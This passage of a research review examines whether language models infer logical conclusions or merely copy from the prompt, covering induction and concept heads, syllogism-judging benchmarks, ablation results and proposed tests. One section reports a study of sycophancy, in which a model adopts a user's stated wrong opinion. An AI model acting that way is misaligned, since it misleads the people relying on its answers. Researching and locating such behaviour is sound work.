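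It may also depend on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are signals that make a model perform a task it has seen in examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for giving a word's opposite from prompts in different formats. They added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to "salty":

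- The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- The vector from French examples instead raised "su", apparently the start of the French word "sucré", by 31 points.
- The vector from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points.

A largely separate set of heads represented the concept more consistently. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format, although they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. The experiment tested relations between words, not identity rules, so it is only indirect evidence about Yang and colleagues' variables. But a logical rule should apply the same way whether an argument appears in a list or in a multiple-choice question.

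The task itself is also simple. Wessel describes it as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". On this description, a model copies from the first column for ABA and from the second for ABB. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the symbolic induction heads attend mainly based on position within an example.

Other tasks require more than copying from a column. In one, "[i j k]" becomes "[i j l]", and the model has to change the last letter of a new group in the same way. Llama-3.1 70B got 99.2% of these problems right, again using the three stages. MLPs after the retrieval heads seemed to turn the retrieved letter into the next one in the alphabet. The three stages also appeared when the model had to supply synonyms or antonyms, but the symbolic induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). The tasks therefore share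 the three stages, but no single set of heads applies every rule.

### Token and concept induction heads

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examines copying in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find concept heads, the researchers used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output just before the model would repeat the word. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w". If a head also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it probably carries information about the whole word. Concept heads attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, where models tend to store its meaning,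 while token induction heads attend to its first token.

The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed them. The models had to complete the last item. Ablating each type of head in Llama-2-7B had quite different effects:

| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
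| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Mostly intact | Large drop in accuracy |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use their spelling or their meaning. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and removing token induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia.

Without its top 32 token induction heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text that it would normally have repeated exactly. For example, "in many cases" became "many times". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a single line of code that does the same thing.

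In another experiment, the researchers recorded the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They inserted these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the model wrote "child" in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives further evidence that concept heads isolate meaning. Transforming Llama-2-7B's activations with these heads' weights raised accuracy on sums such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" from 47% to 80%.

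Meaning can also determine where a head attends. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks. After a new complaint, certain heads attend to the labels that followed other complaints and copy "bar". Gao and Gao describe these heads as, in effect, induction heads that match by class. On one set of prompts, replacing an example sentence with one from the opposite class, while keeping its label, cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class had almost no effect.

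### What counts as mere copying

If copying means only strict induction, the ABA results show that many models can do more than copy. Copying can also mean fetching any information from the prompt, including a meaning or a place in a pattern. But a theorem prover that applies modus ponens also copies in this broader sense, so classifying a model's answer as copied does not show whether the model was sensitive to validity.

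Concept induction makes the copying account harder to rule out. A model that states a conclusion in new words or another language cannot have used strict induction alone, but it might still have copied the meaning of a clause without checking that the clause follows. Concept induction might also explain slips like "Sam makes dinner" in Chan and colleagues' experiment, since a head that carries the meaning of "made" could lead a model to write the wrong tense.

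Symbolic induction seems closer to logic because it largely doesn't depend on content. Modus ponens works for any P and Q, and the ABA rule works for any two tokens. But an identity pattern is not an entailment. The premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion if they are true, while two lines that follow ABA only make it reasonable to expect that the third will too. The third line could end in "ixe" without contradicting anything.

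Invalid arguments can have equally abstract patterns. A prompt might contain two examples of "If P, then Q. Q. Therefore, P", each about different people and events. A mechanism that completes patterns over variables could apply this form to a third case and commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A mechanism must ignore content to follow a logical rule, but ignoring content doesn't show that the rule is valid. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Feucht and colleagues compared valid arguments with invalid ones.

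It is also unclear whether symbolic induction heads would help with a single argument like the one about Ann and Sam, which has no earlier examples for them to attend to. Wessel's patching shows that the later stages can follow a rule from outside the prompt, so words like "if" and "then" might activate a rule the model learned in training, but none of these experiments tested that. Symbolic induction heads are more likely to matter in problems like Hong and colleagues', where the prompt includes several solved examples.

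One interpretation is that these heads are building blocks for symbolic reasoning. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the model first works out which variable comes next and only then looks up its value. To apply modus ponens to arbitrary sentences, a system must similarly keep a sentence's role separate from its content. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence of such roles in seven language models. When they replaced a model's internal representations with ones built from a formula that pairs each item with its role, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. In GPT-OSS-20b, this worked on logic, arithmetic, code and language tasks. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Such roles would let a model distinguish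 "If P, then Q" from "If Q, then P", but it would still need to use that distinction correctly when drawing a conclusion.

The other interpretation is that the heads perform a more flexible kind of pattern completion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that induction heads, helped by heads that recognise the current context, could explain many of the patterns that models learn from a prompt, but it leaves open whether this circuit could learn abstract relations. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that logic may describe the problem a network has learned to solve, even if the network's own processes only approximate logical rules. The partial dependence on tokens in Gemma and Qwen is consistent with this view, but also with an imperfect symbolic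 mechanism.

The two interpretations largely agree about what the heads do in these experiments, but they predict different behavior when following a familiar pattern leads to an invalid conclusion. If a prompt gave several examples of affirming the consequent, a pattern completer should continue the fallacy. A model that used the same variables to apply logical rules should be somewhat less likely to do so, although it might still imitate the examples because its training rewards predicting the text.

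## Deduction by instruction-tuned models

A mechanism that only completes familiar patterns would complete a common fallacy as readily as a valid argument. One way to test whether a model does more than complete patterns is to ask it whether an argument is valid. Instruction-tuned models have learned to answer such questions, so their wrong answers count as mistakes about logic, whereas a base model's continuation is harder to classify.

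### Judging 160 syllogisms

In December 2025, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* reported how well 14 instruction-tuned models judge syllogisms. Each prompt gave two premises and a conclusion and asked the model to answer "correct" if the conclusion follows and "incorrect" if it doesn't. Each model judged 160 syllogisms using four prompt styles and three levels of output randomness, for a total of 26,880 judgements across all models. Six models were right more than 95% of the time, and five were right less than 70% of the time. The table gives percentages for seven of the 14, and for a model that always answers "incorrect".

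| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Reported belief bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100 | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 100 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 99.7 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 42.8 | 99.7 | +28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8 | 46.7 | 90.8 | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | 46.1 | −13.7 |
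| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 59.2 | 16.2 | 98.0 | +46.9 |
| Always "incorrect" | 52.5 | 0 | 100 | +52.4 |

The rejection rates follow from the study's figures for precision (the share of accepted arguments that were valid) and recall (the share of valid arguments that the model accepted). The researchers describe the top group as scoring above 97% on both, but only four of the six models do: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6. Each of the four judged invalid arguments 1,008 times and never accepted one.

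A fixed repetition rule could not distinguish valid syllogisms from invalid ones, because each of the three terms occurs twice in a complete syllogism whether or not the conclusion follows. "All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers" mentions birds, feathers and robins twice each. An invalid argument that concludes that roses are flowers because both need water also mentions each of its terms twice. Copying can't settle the answer either, because the instructions in every prompt contain both "correct" and "incorrect".

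Some of the invalid arguments closely resemble the fallacy that most of the 13 base models reproduced. In one, the premises are that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. Earlier models also had trouble with such arguments. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, summarises previous research in which pre-trained models avoided answering that no conclusion follows.

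The contrast with the base models doesn't show that instruction tuning taught the newer models logic. The 14-model study included no base models, and judging a finished argument is a different task from completing one. Munjal and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on school mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B solved about 33 percentage points fewer problems than the base version. The two versions used different sampling methods, which may explain some of the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that base models lack the relevant abilities before tuning.

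### Cues that could give the invalid arguments away

The set contains 76 valid and 84 invalid syllogisms, so always giving the same answer scores at most 52.5%. The 160 items come from only 40 handwritten arguments, 19 valid and 21 invalid. Each appears in its original form, with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", with its premises in the opposite order, and with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time, so it was not relying on familiar subject matter or on the order of the premises.

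These variants leave other cues in place. The study illustrates its categories with four short arguments, and a fifth example comes from its description of the nonsense versions:

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Position of the shared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. | Robins have feathers. | Yes | Start of one premise, end of the other |
| All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. | Whales walk. | Yes | Start of one premise, end of the other |
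| All flowers need water. Roses need water. | Roses are flowers. | No | End of both |
| All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. | Mice are insects. | No | End of both |
| All calculators are machines. All computers are calculators. | Some machines are not computers. | No | Start of one premise, end of the other |

A model could classify the first four correctly by answering "incorrect" whenever the shared term ends both premises. Using nonsense words or changing the premise order would not expose this shortcut. The shortcut fails on the calculators and would also reject valid arguments like "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are C".

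A model could use another cue to reject the calculator argument, whose conclusion is negative although both premises are affirmative. This cue is always reliable, because a negative conclusion never follows from two affirmative premises in a syllogism. Logicians have long tested validity with a handful of such rules about where terms and negations occur, and a model that applied all of them would judge validity correctly. But 40 arguments may be too few to tell whether the 14 models apply a complete set of rules or just two or three that happen to suffice. A test on all 256 forms of syllogism would make it much harder for an incomplete set to succeed.

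### Belief bias and a habit of answering "incorrect"

Believability does not help a model judge validity in this set. The study's totals imply that 18 syllogisms are valid and believable, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A model that accepted every believable conclusion and rejected the rest would be right on 82 of the 160, or 51%.

The same imbalance makes the reported belief bias hard to interpret. The researchers measured it as accuracy when validity and believability agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. They counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most items on which the two agree are invalid (64 of 82), and most on which they conflict are valid (58 of 78). A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore have a measured belief bias of 52 points.

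Llama 3.2 3B comes close to rejecting every argument. If it accepted 16.2% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones regardless of content, its belief bias would be about 43 points, close to the 46.9 the study reports. For the Qwen3-Next Thinking model, the same calculation gives 30 points, slightly more than the 28 reported. The weaker models' apparent preference for believable conclusions thus comes mostly from rejecting too many arguments, whereas Gemma 3 27B's negative score comes from accepting too many.

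A balanced set avoids this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes one with 960 syllogisms divided evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability. On such a set, a model that always gave the same answer would show no belief bias.

### Written steps as short lookups

Several of the best models in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, can generate a long chain of thought before their visible answer, so a one-word verdict may follow many written steps. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Out of 6,720 judgements with each prompt, 389 were right only without the instruction and 374 only with it. But the prompt with this instruction still required a one-word response, so models without separate reasoning could not write out their steps.

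Nguyen and colleagues examined the internal workings of models that write out their reasoning steps. They studied post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3 models and phi-4), whereas the syllogism study and similar circuit analyses used base models. In one of their problems, O, M, J and F are true, the rules include "If O then U" and "If M then N", and the question is whether N is true. Given several worked examples, the model lists the known facts. It then writes a fact and the number of a rule, writes the conclusion, adds it to the list and repeats these steps until it reaches N.

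Most of this text is easy to produce by copying. Once a model has written "M" and "Rule5", it can find rule 5 in the prompt and repeat the letter after "then". It can update the list by repeating the previous one with a letter added. The researchers fed the models correct solutions and recorded the probability the models gave to each next token. They found that the models were uncertain about three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another and which rule to apply.

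A low probability for the expected fact doesn't always indicate a logical difficulty, however. In the example, M and rule 5 prove N in one step, but the expected solution first derives U from O, which the proof doesn't need. It includes this step because the worked examples follow a fixed search order. A model that went straight to M would be reasoning correctly but would give "O" a low probability.

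Researchers can also change this order in the worked examples. A breadth-first search uses the existing facts before following up a new conclusion, while a depth-first search follows it up immediately. Both orders are logically sound. Nguyen and colleagues found heads that respond to the demonstrated order, but the effects of these heads were weaker and less consistent across models and prompts than those of the heads that select facts and rules.

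The choice of rule comes closest to a simple lookup, because the model has just written the fact that the rule must match. In Llama, patching a single head restored more than 30% of the logit difference for this choice. One experiment changed only the fact in the model's written step. The rules included "If I then A" and "If V then Q", so changing the written "I" to "V" made the second rule correct instead of the first. Patching about 3% of the heads at the point where the model chooses a rule restored nearly all of the original preference. The written steps therefore affect what the model does next and are not just commentary on a decision it has already made.

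When a model writes out its steps, each step may need only a short lookup, as in the small transformers that wrote out their chains of implications. Copying then explains how the model writes "N" after "M" and "Rule5", but the reasoning lies in selecting M and rule 5. That selection is also a form of matching, but it has to track whether each letter is a condition or a conclusion in a rule. In the example, F is a known fact and appears after "then" in two rules. Using either rule to infer its conditions from F would affirm the consequent.

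Even the intact models got many steps wrong. Counting the errors in which a model matched a fact to the wrong side of a rule would show how often the models ignored the direction of "if … then".

### Removing the heads that choose

For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues removed about 1% of a model's heads, choosing those most influential in making the decision and those most influential in reading the information it depends on. They also removed all three sets together, about 3% of the heads. The table gives the percentage of correct steps after each removal on the researchers' own problems, with seven worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the percentage of outputs that still followed the required format after the removal of all three sets.

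| Model | Fact heads removed | Stopping heads removed | Rule heads removed | All three removed | Format intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| phi-4 | 36.3 | 60.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Three of the four models kept the format in at least 89% of outputs while getting almost every step wrong. Qwen3-4B also lost the format, so its result is weaker evidence about reasoning in particular. But when the researchers removed only its rule heads, it kept the format every time and got 0.6% of its steps right. At most ten of Llama's 1,024 heads are rule heads.

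Removing random heads did much less damage, even when the number removed from each layer matched the combined set. This control matters because the influential heads are concentrated in certain layers, where removing any heads might have been harmful.

An output from phi-4 illustrates what the model can still do without the three sets of heads. The problem uses invented categories: Rex is a jompus, every jompus is an impus, and so on through several more categories to the conclusion that Rex is large. The intact model follows this chain. Without the heads, phi-4 starts correctly with the statement that Rex is a jompus, but then cites rules 1 to 7 in numerical order, whether or not they apply. It concludes that Rex is a "pmpus" and a "lmpus", words that don't occur in the problem. It still adds each new category to its list of known facts.

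In this example, the model can still repeat what it has just written and follow the template, but it no longer selects rules that fit. This separates routine copying from the choice of step. The invented words indicate that the model has also become worse at reading the prompt, as expected, since the removed sets include heads that read facts and rules. The experiment therefore shows that the removed heads are necessary for written deduction, but not that the deciding heads do anything beyond matching letters.

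Performance also fell on both logic benchmarks. ProntoQA uses invented categories like those in the Rex problem and asks whether a statement is true or false. ProofWriter also allows "unknown", so guessing gives 33%. Removing all three sets left the four models with scores between 33% and 41% on ProofWriter. On ProntoQA, phi-4 scored 35% and the others scored almost nothing, although guessing would give 50%.

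Scores that far below chance partly reflect failures to finish or to keep the required format. Llama scored zero on ProntoQA because it repeated steps until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Both Qwen3 models kept the format in only 1% to 44% of outputs on these benchmarks. Phi-4 provides the clearest evidence of poor logic, because it kept the format more than 99% of the time on both tests and still scored at or near chance on ProofWriter and below chance on ProntoQA.

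In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, removing the heads for one decision had about as little effect on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, as removing random heads. It lowered scores more in Llama and Qwen3-4B, especially when the rule heads were removed. Removing all three sets lowered MMLU scores further, though much less than it lowered scores on the logic tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the larger removal also eliminates heads that would otherwise compensate by reading the same information.

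Some heads contribute to more than one decision. Head 17.24 in Llama, for example, helps choose both facts and rules. When the researchers ranked the heads again using two prompts that described the steps in ordinary sentences, at least three of the top five heads for every role in Llama stayed the same. But all the prompts kept the same sequence of steps, so it is unclear whether a model uses these heads when the prompt doesn't set the form of its reasoning.

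### Proofs by frontier models

The most capable models now do far more than select rules from a short list. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and the result has a formal proof in the Lean 4 proof language. On their blog, *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement of its own refutation in the same week.

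Induction and name tracking can only repeat what is already in the text, so a model with nothing else could not have produced such a proof. This rules out the two-circuit model as a general account of what language models do. But a model that can prove new theorems may still contain the heads that copy, and it might use them to complete the argument about Ann and Sam, because copying gives the right answer there with very little computation.

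## Arguments and interventions that separate copying from inference

Copying and inference both give the answer that Sam made dinner, so an experiment can separate them only by using cases where their answers differ. An ideal experiment would change whether an argument is valid without changing what the prompt repeats, trace the attention heads responsible, explain the model's mistakes, and include irrelevant premises, but none of the main experiments does all four.

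### What each experiment could detect

The table covers eight of these experiments. One uses PropLogic-MI, a benchmark of truth-value problems that Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

| Study | Validity varied, repetition fixed | Heads traced | Errors explained | Distracting premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
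| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly, in later work | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only described | No |
| *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Partly, by swapping "and" and "or" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | Partly, by changing truth values | Partly | No | No |
| Maltoni and Ferrara | Yes | Partly, from attention patterns | No | Yes |
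| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kean and Boix-Adsera | Yes | No | No | No |

The "yes" entries in the second column vary in strength. Each of Chan and colleagues' two forms repeats a different clause of the conditional, so the name that occurs only once changes from Sam to Ann. Kean and Boix-Adsera matched their arguments more closely. In the complete arguments their models judged, both propositions occur twice whether or not the conclusion follows. Half of the rules also had a negated consequent ("if A, then not B"), and valid and invalid arguments were equally common in each half.

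In this design, counting negations doesn't show whether an argument is valid. When the consequent isn't negated, modus ponens and affirming the consequent contain no negations, while modus tollens and denying the antecedent contain two each. When the consequent is negated, all four forms contain two, if "not not B" is simplified to "B".

Two of Maltoni and Ferrara's examples show that similar matching is possible for longer chains. The rules K>F, C>D, B>C, A>B and D>E imply A>E. The rules E>F, C>K, B>C, A>B and D>E do not imply A>F. Including the query, each problem has five letters that occur twice and two that occur once.

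Nguyen and colleagues kept only problems whose queried statement could be inferred from the rules and facts. Their experiments therefore show which heads select the steps of a proof, but not what those heads do when no proof exists.

### Predictions for seven arguments

Let A stand for "Ann had lunch", S for "Sam made dinner", B for "Beth went out" and T for "Tom stayed in". Each prompt ends with "Therefore,". The unrepeated-name rule starts with a name that has occurred only once and copies the rest of that person's clause. Clause-level induction finds the earlier occurrence of the last premise and repeats the clause that came after it.

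| Premises | Unrepeated-name rule | Clause-level induction | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then S. A. | S | S | S |
| S if A. A. | S | A | S |
| If A then S. Not S. | A | Not S, if it ignores the "not" when matching | Not A |
| If A then S. S. | A | S | Nothing about A |
| A and S. A. | S | S | S |
| A or S. A. | S | S | S does not follow |
| If A then S. If B then T. A. | S, B or T | S | S |

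The first row shows why ordinary modus ponens is a poor test. Its clauses have the form "A S … A", which induction continues with "S". Clause-level induction is a hypothetical mechanism, however. A strict induction head could not perform it, because the prompt ends in "Therefore," rather than the repeated clause. The mechanism would need heads that carry the meaning of a whole clause, whereas Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads carry the meanings of words.

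Reversing the clauses distinguishes clause-level induction from logical inference. In "Sam made dinner if Ann had lunch. Ann had lunch.", the second "Ann had lunch" directly follows the first, so clause-level induction repeats the premise. The unrepeated-name rule still gives the valid answer, "Sam".

A change in accuracy after such a reversal is weak evidence of copying, because models can be sensitive to order for other reasons. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the order of whole premises in arguments from generalisations that allow exceptions. Without worked examples, models typically did better on this kind of modus ponens when the particular fact came before the generalisation, but with worked examples they often did better with the opposite order. On chains of generalisations, putting the particular premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from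 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. A test of clause-level induction should therefore look for the specific wrong answer, "Ann had lunch".

The fourth row also counts against clause-level induction, which predicts that a model will restate "Sam made dinner". That answer would at least be valid, but most of the 13 base models in Chan and colleagues' experiment wrote "Ann had lunch".

In the third row, the valid conclusion by modus tollens is "Ann did not have lunch", but the unrepeated-name rule leaves out the negation and produces "Ann had lunch". A looser copying mechanism might take "did not" from "Sam did not make dinner", but induction would then continue with "make". The correct word, "have", does not occur in the prompt. However, the unrepeated-name rule gives the correct completion if the second premise is "It is not the case that Sam made dinner" and the prompt ends in "Therefore,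 it is not the case that".

In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), most models did worst on modus tollens among the valid forms and on affirming the consequent among the fallacies. A rule that copies the unrepeated name would give the wrong answer on both. But the study scored the probabilities of fixed answers such as "yes", which this rule doesn't produce, and modus tollens may be harder because it requires more steps.

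Logic, clause-level induction and the unrepeated-name rule give different results for this valid argument: "Sam made dinner if Ann had lunch. Tom stayed in if Beth went out. Ann had lunch." Logic gives Sam. Clause-level induction gives Tom, because his clause comes directly after the first mention of Ann's lunch. The unrepeated-name rule cannot choose among Sam, Tom and Beth, because each name appears only once.

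Even here, a correct answer would not establish inference, because a model could find the sentence that contains the repeated clause and output that sentence's other clause. This "partner rule" gives the right answer here and for every valid argument in the table except modus tollens. It fails on the invalid arguments "If A then S. S." and "A or S. A.", but a model that never drew conclusions would pass both. No single argument is enough, so a useful set needs valid and invalid arguments, different clause orders, negation and more than one connective.

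### Removing the copying heads

The most direct internal test would be to ablate the IOI heads and the induction heads while a model completes matched valid and invalid arguments. No published study appears to have done this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model prefers "Sam" to "Ann" by 3 points after a modus ponens prompt and "Ann" to "Sam" by 3 points after a prompt that affirms the consequent. If removing the copying heads reduced both preferences to about 0.3, this would support the copying account. If it reduced only the preference for the fallacious answer, some other mechanism must support the valid conclusion.

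The first result would also occur if a model inferred the answer and used its name movers only to output it. Removing the earlier heads that detect repetition would be a better test. If the model still produced the valid conclusion, it could not be selecting that conclusion by repetition, unless other heads had taken over the detection.

Backup and negative name movers create a further problem, because a small overall effect from ablation can conceal large effects in opposite directions. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small on prompts where "Bob" was correct and "Alice" was the repeated name. Replacing the outputs of the two negative name movers with averages strengthened the preference for Bob by 2.27. Also replacing those of the three main name movers left a net gain of only 0.14, so removing the main heads after the negative ones reduced the preference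 by about 2.13. Wang and colleagues had found that removing the same three main heads from the intact model lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

Varying the strength of an intervention could help to distinguish these cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, swapping their outputs between paired prompts at seven strengths. At strength *k*, the swap multiplies the part of the output that differs between the two prompts by

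λ = 1 − 2*k*

A strength of ½ removes the difference between the two outputs, a strength of 1 exchanges them, and a strength of 4 reverses the difference and makes it seven times as large. The design includes ten heads in later layers, which the swap can affect, and ten in earlier layers, which it can't. A head that always works against the name movers should respond even to a weak intervention, whereas a true backup might respond only to a strong one.

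For larger models, researchers would first have to find the heads to remove. For induction heads, they could follow *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which ablates the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compares the result with ablating random heads from the same layers. It replaces the heads' outputs with averages over sentences from ten genres of English, which would be unlikely to preserve the effect of "if … then".

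Experiments should also measure more than accuracy. Llama's accuracy levelled off at about 55% when Chen, Yan and colleagues removed heads, which could mean that it always gave the same answer. Measuring its preferences on matched valid and invalid prompts would show whether it did.

Researchers could also search for heads whose removal stops the fallacy but leaves modus ponens intact. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a similar criterion to study sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They removed each head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in turn and ranked the heads by the model's resulting accuracy with and without a stated wrong opinion. Removing a single head raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most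 6%. An equally selective effect on fallacies would show that a model reaches valid and invalid conclusions partly by different routes, which a model with only the two copying circuits would not have.

### Changing validity but not repetition

Two prompts can differ in validity and in almost nothing else:

- "Ann had lunch only if Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"
- "Ann had lunch even if Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"

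The first set of premises entails that Sam made dinner, but the second does not. The names and clauses appear in the same order in both sets, so the unrepeated-name rule, clause-level induction and the partner rule all predict "Sam made dinner" for both. "Even if" makes a better contrast than "if" because people often interpret "if" as "if and only if".

An equally strong preference for "Sam" in both prompts would support copying, provided the model understands "only if" in other contexts. A weaker preference after "even if" would support inference, though the phrase is a little unnatural here and might make any continuation less predictable. Using several pairs of phrases would reduce this risk.

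If the preference changes, patching can locate the heads that carry the difference. Patching a name mover that copied "Sam" equally strongly in both prompts would have no effect, even if that head wrote the answer. Patching would therefore help find the components that respond to validity, while ablation would help find those that produce the name.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of the original logit difference that each patch restored. They discarded pairs of prompts whose logit differences were less than 0.5 apart, since dividing by a number close to zero gives unstable scores. This filter would bias a test of validity. The copying account predicts that the model will respond the same way to both prompts, so the filter would remove the pairs that support that account. Researchers should report how many pairs they discard and how the model completes them.

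Replacing only "and" with "or" also tests whether a model is copying or inferring. A model that copies should favour S equally after "A and S. A." and "A or S. A.", while a model that infers should favour S much less after the "or" version. Some heads in Gemma-2-27B respond to this swap, which is evidence that the model is inferring in Hong and colleagues' problem.

However, a head that reads the connective might reflect only a tendency to repeat S after "A and S". The argument "A or S. Not A." tests this, because S follows from an "or" premise. A model that infers should favour S after "or" when the second premise denies A, but not when it affirms A. A fixed response to each connective could not produce this pattern, and neither could the copying rules, which favour S in both cases.

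Such tests are harder to interpret when the same heads do several jobs. Hong and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with three layers of three heads, only on their logic problem, and it solved every test problem. For questions about the one-premise rule, the second layer had already produced the answer, and the third mainly passed it on. For questions about the two-premise rule, the first two layers produced a partial answer and the third refined it. In such a model, removing a head could disrupt both the copying of an answer and the computation that selects it.

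### Scoring the heads on random tokens

Chen, Ying and colleagues found ten heads in Llama that carry the user's opinion, and tested whether these were induction heads. They scored every head for prefix matching and copying, using 30 sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both measures, and none of them was an opinion head.

Researchers could score the heads that matter for a logical argument in the same way. Higher scores would make verbatim copying a more plausible explanation. But the cut-off is relative, so it selects about 51 heads on each measure in any model with 1,024 heads, however well or badly those heads perform induction. Low scores also don't rule out more abstract copying, since Yang and colleagues found that the scores barely correlate with symbolic induction.

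Two other experiments from the sycophancy study test looser forms of copying. In one, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user gave the answer's letter. A logical argument could likewise paraphrase its second premise to prevent verbatim matching, although heads that copy meanings might still connect the two versions.

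The other experiment moved a head's output from one question to an unrelated one. Moving the output of answer-retrieving heads strongly raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of this effect. Chen, Ying and colleagues interpret this as evidence that opinion heads carry a reference to an answer in the original prompt, not the answer itself. This evidence is limited, because a head's output might fail to transfer for other reasons.

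With logical arguments, the prediction can be more specific. Researchers could take a head's output from "If A then S. A." and insert it into the model's run on "Tom stayed in if Beth went out. Tom stayed in. Therefore,". Without this change, the model would complete the second prompt with "Beth".

- If the model now favours "Sam", the head carries a name.
- If it favours "Tom", the head may carry something like "the consequent of the conditional".
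- If it still favours "Beth", the head may carry "the second clause", or nothing that transfers.

The reversed clause order matters because otherwise the consequent would also be the second clause. A result of "Tom" would show that the model represents a clause's logical role, but not that it uses this role only when the conclusion follows.

Running these tests on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model would also be useful. For sycophancy, seven of the ten main opinion heads and nine of the ten main retrieval heads were the same in both versions of Llama. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both, while the average effect of the opinion heads more than doubled after tuning. If logical arguments follow a similar pattern, tuning could strengthen the heads that select a conclusion without changing the heads that output it. Testing only the base model might then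 underestimate the tuned model's sensitivity to validity.

### Predicting mistakes

The copying rules predict particular mistakes. On modus tollens, the unrepeated-name rule and the partner rule both lead to "Ann had lunch", while a form of clause-level induction that ignores "not" repeats "Sam did not make dinner". A copying circuit should make the same mistakes as the model on the same prompts. The IOI circuit largely failed to do this on its own task. The comparison also needs a control circuit with an equally strong bias towards repetition, because such a circuit would match some of the mistakes by chance.

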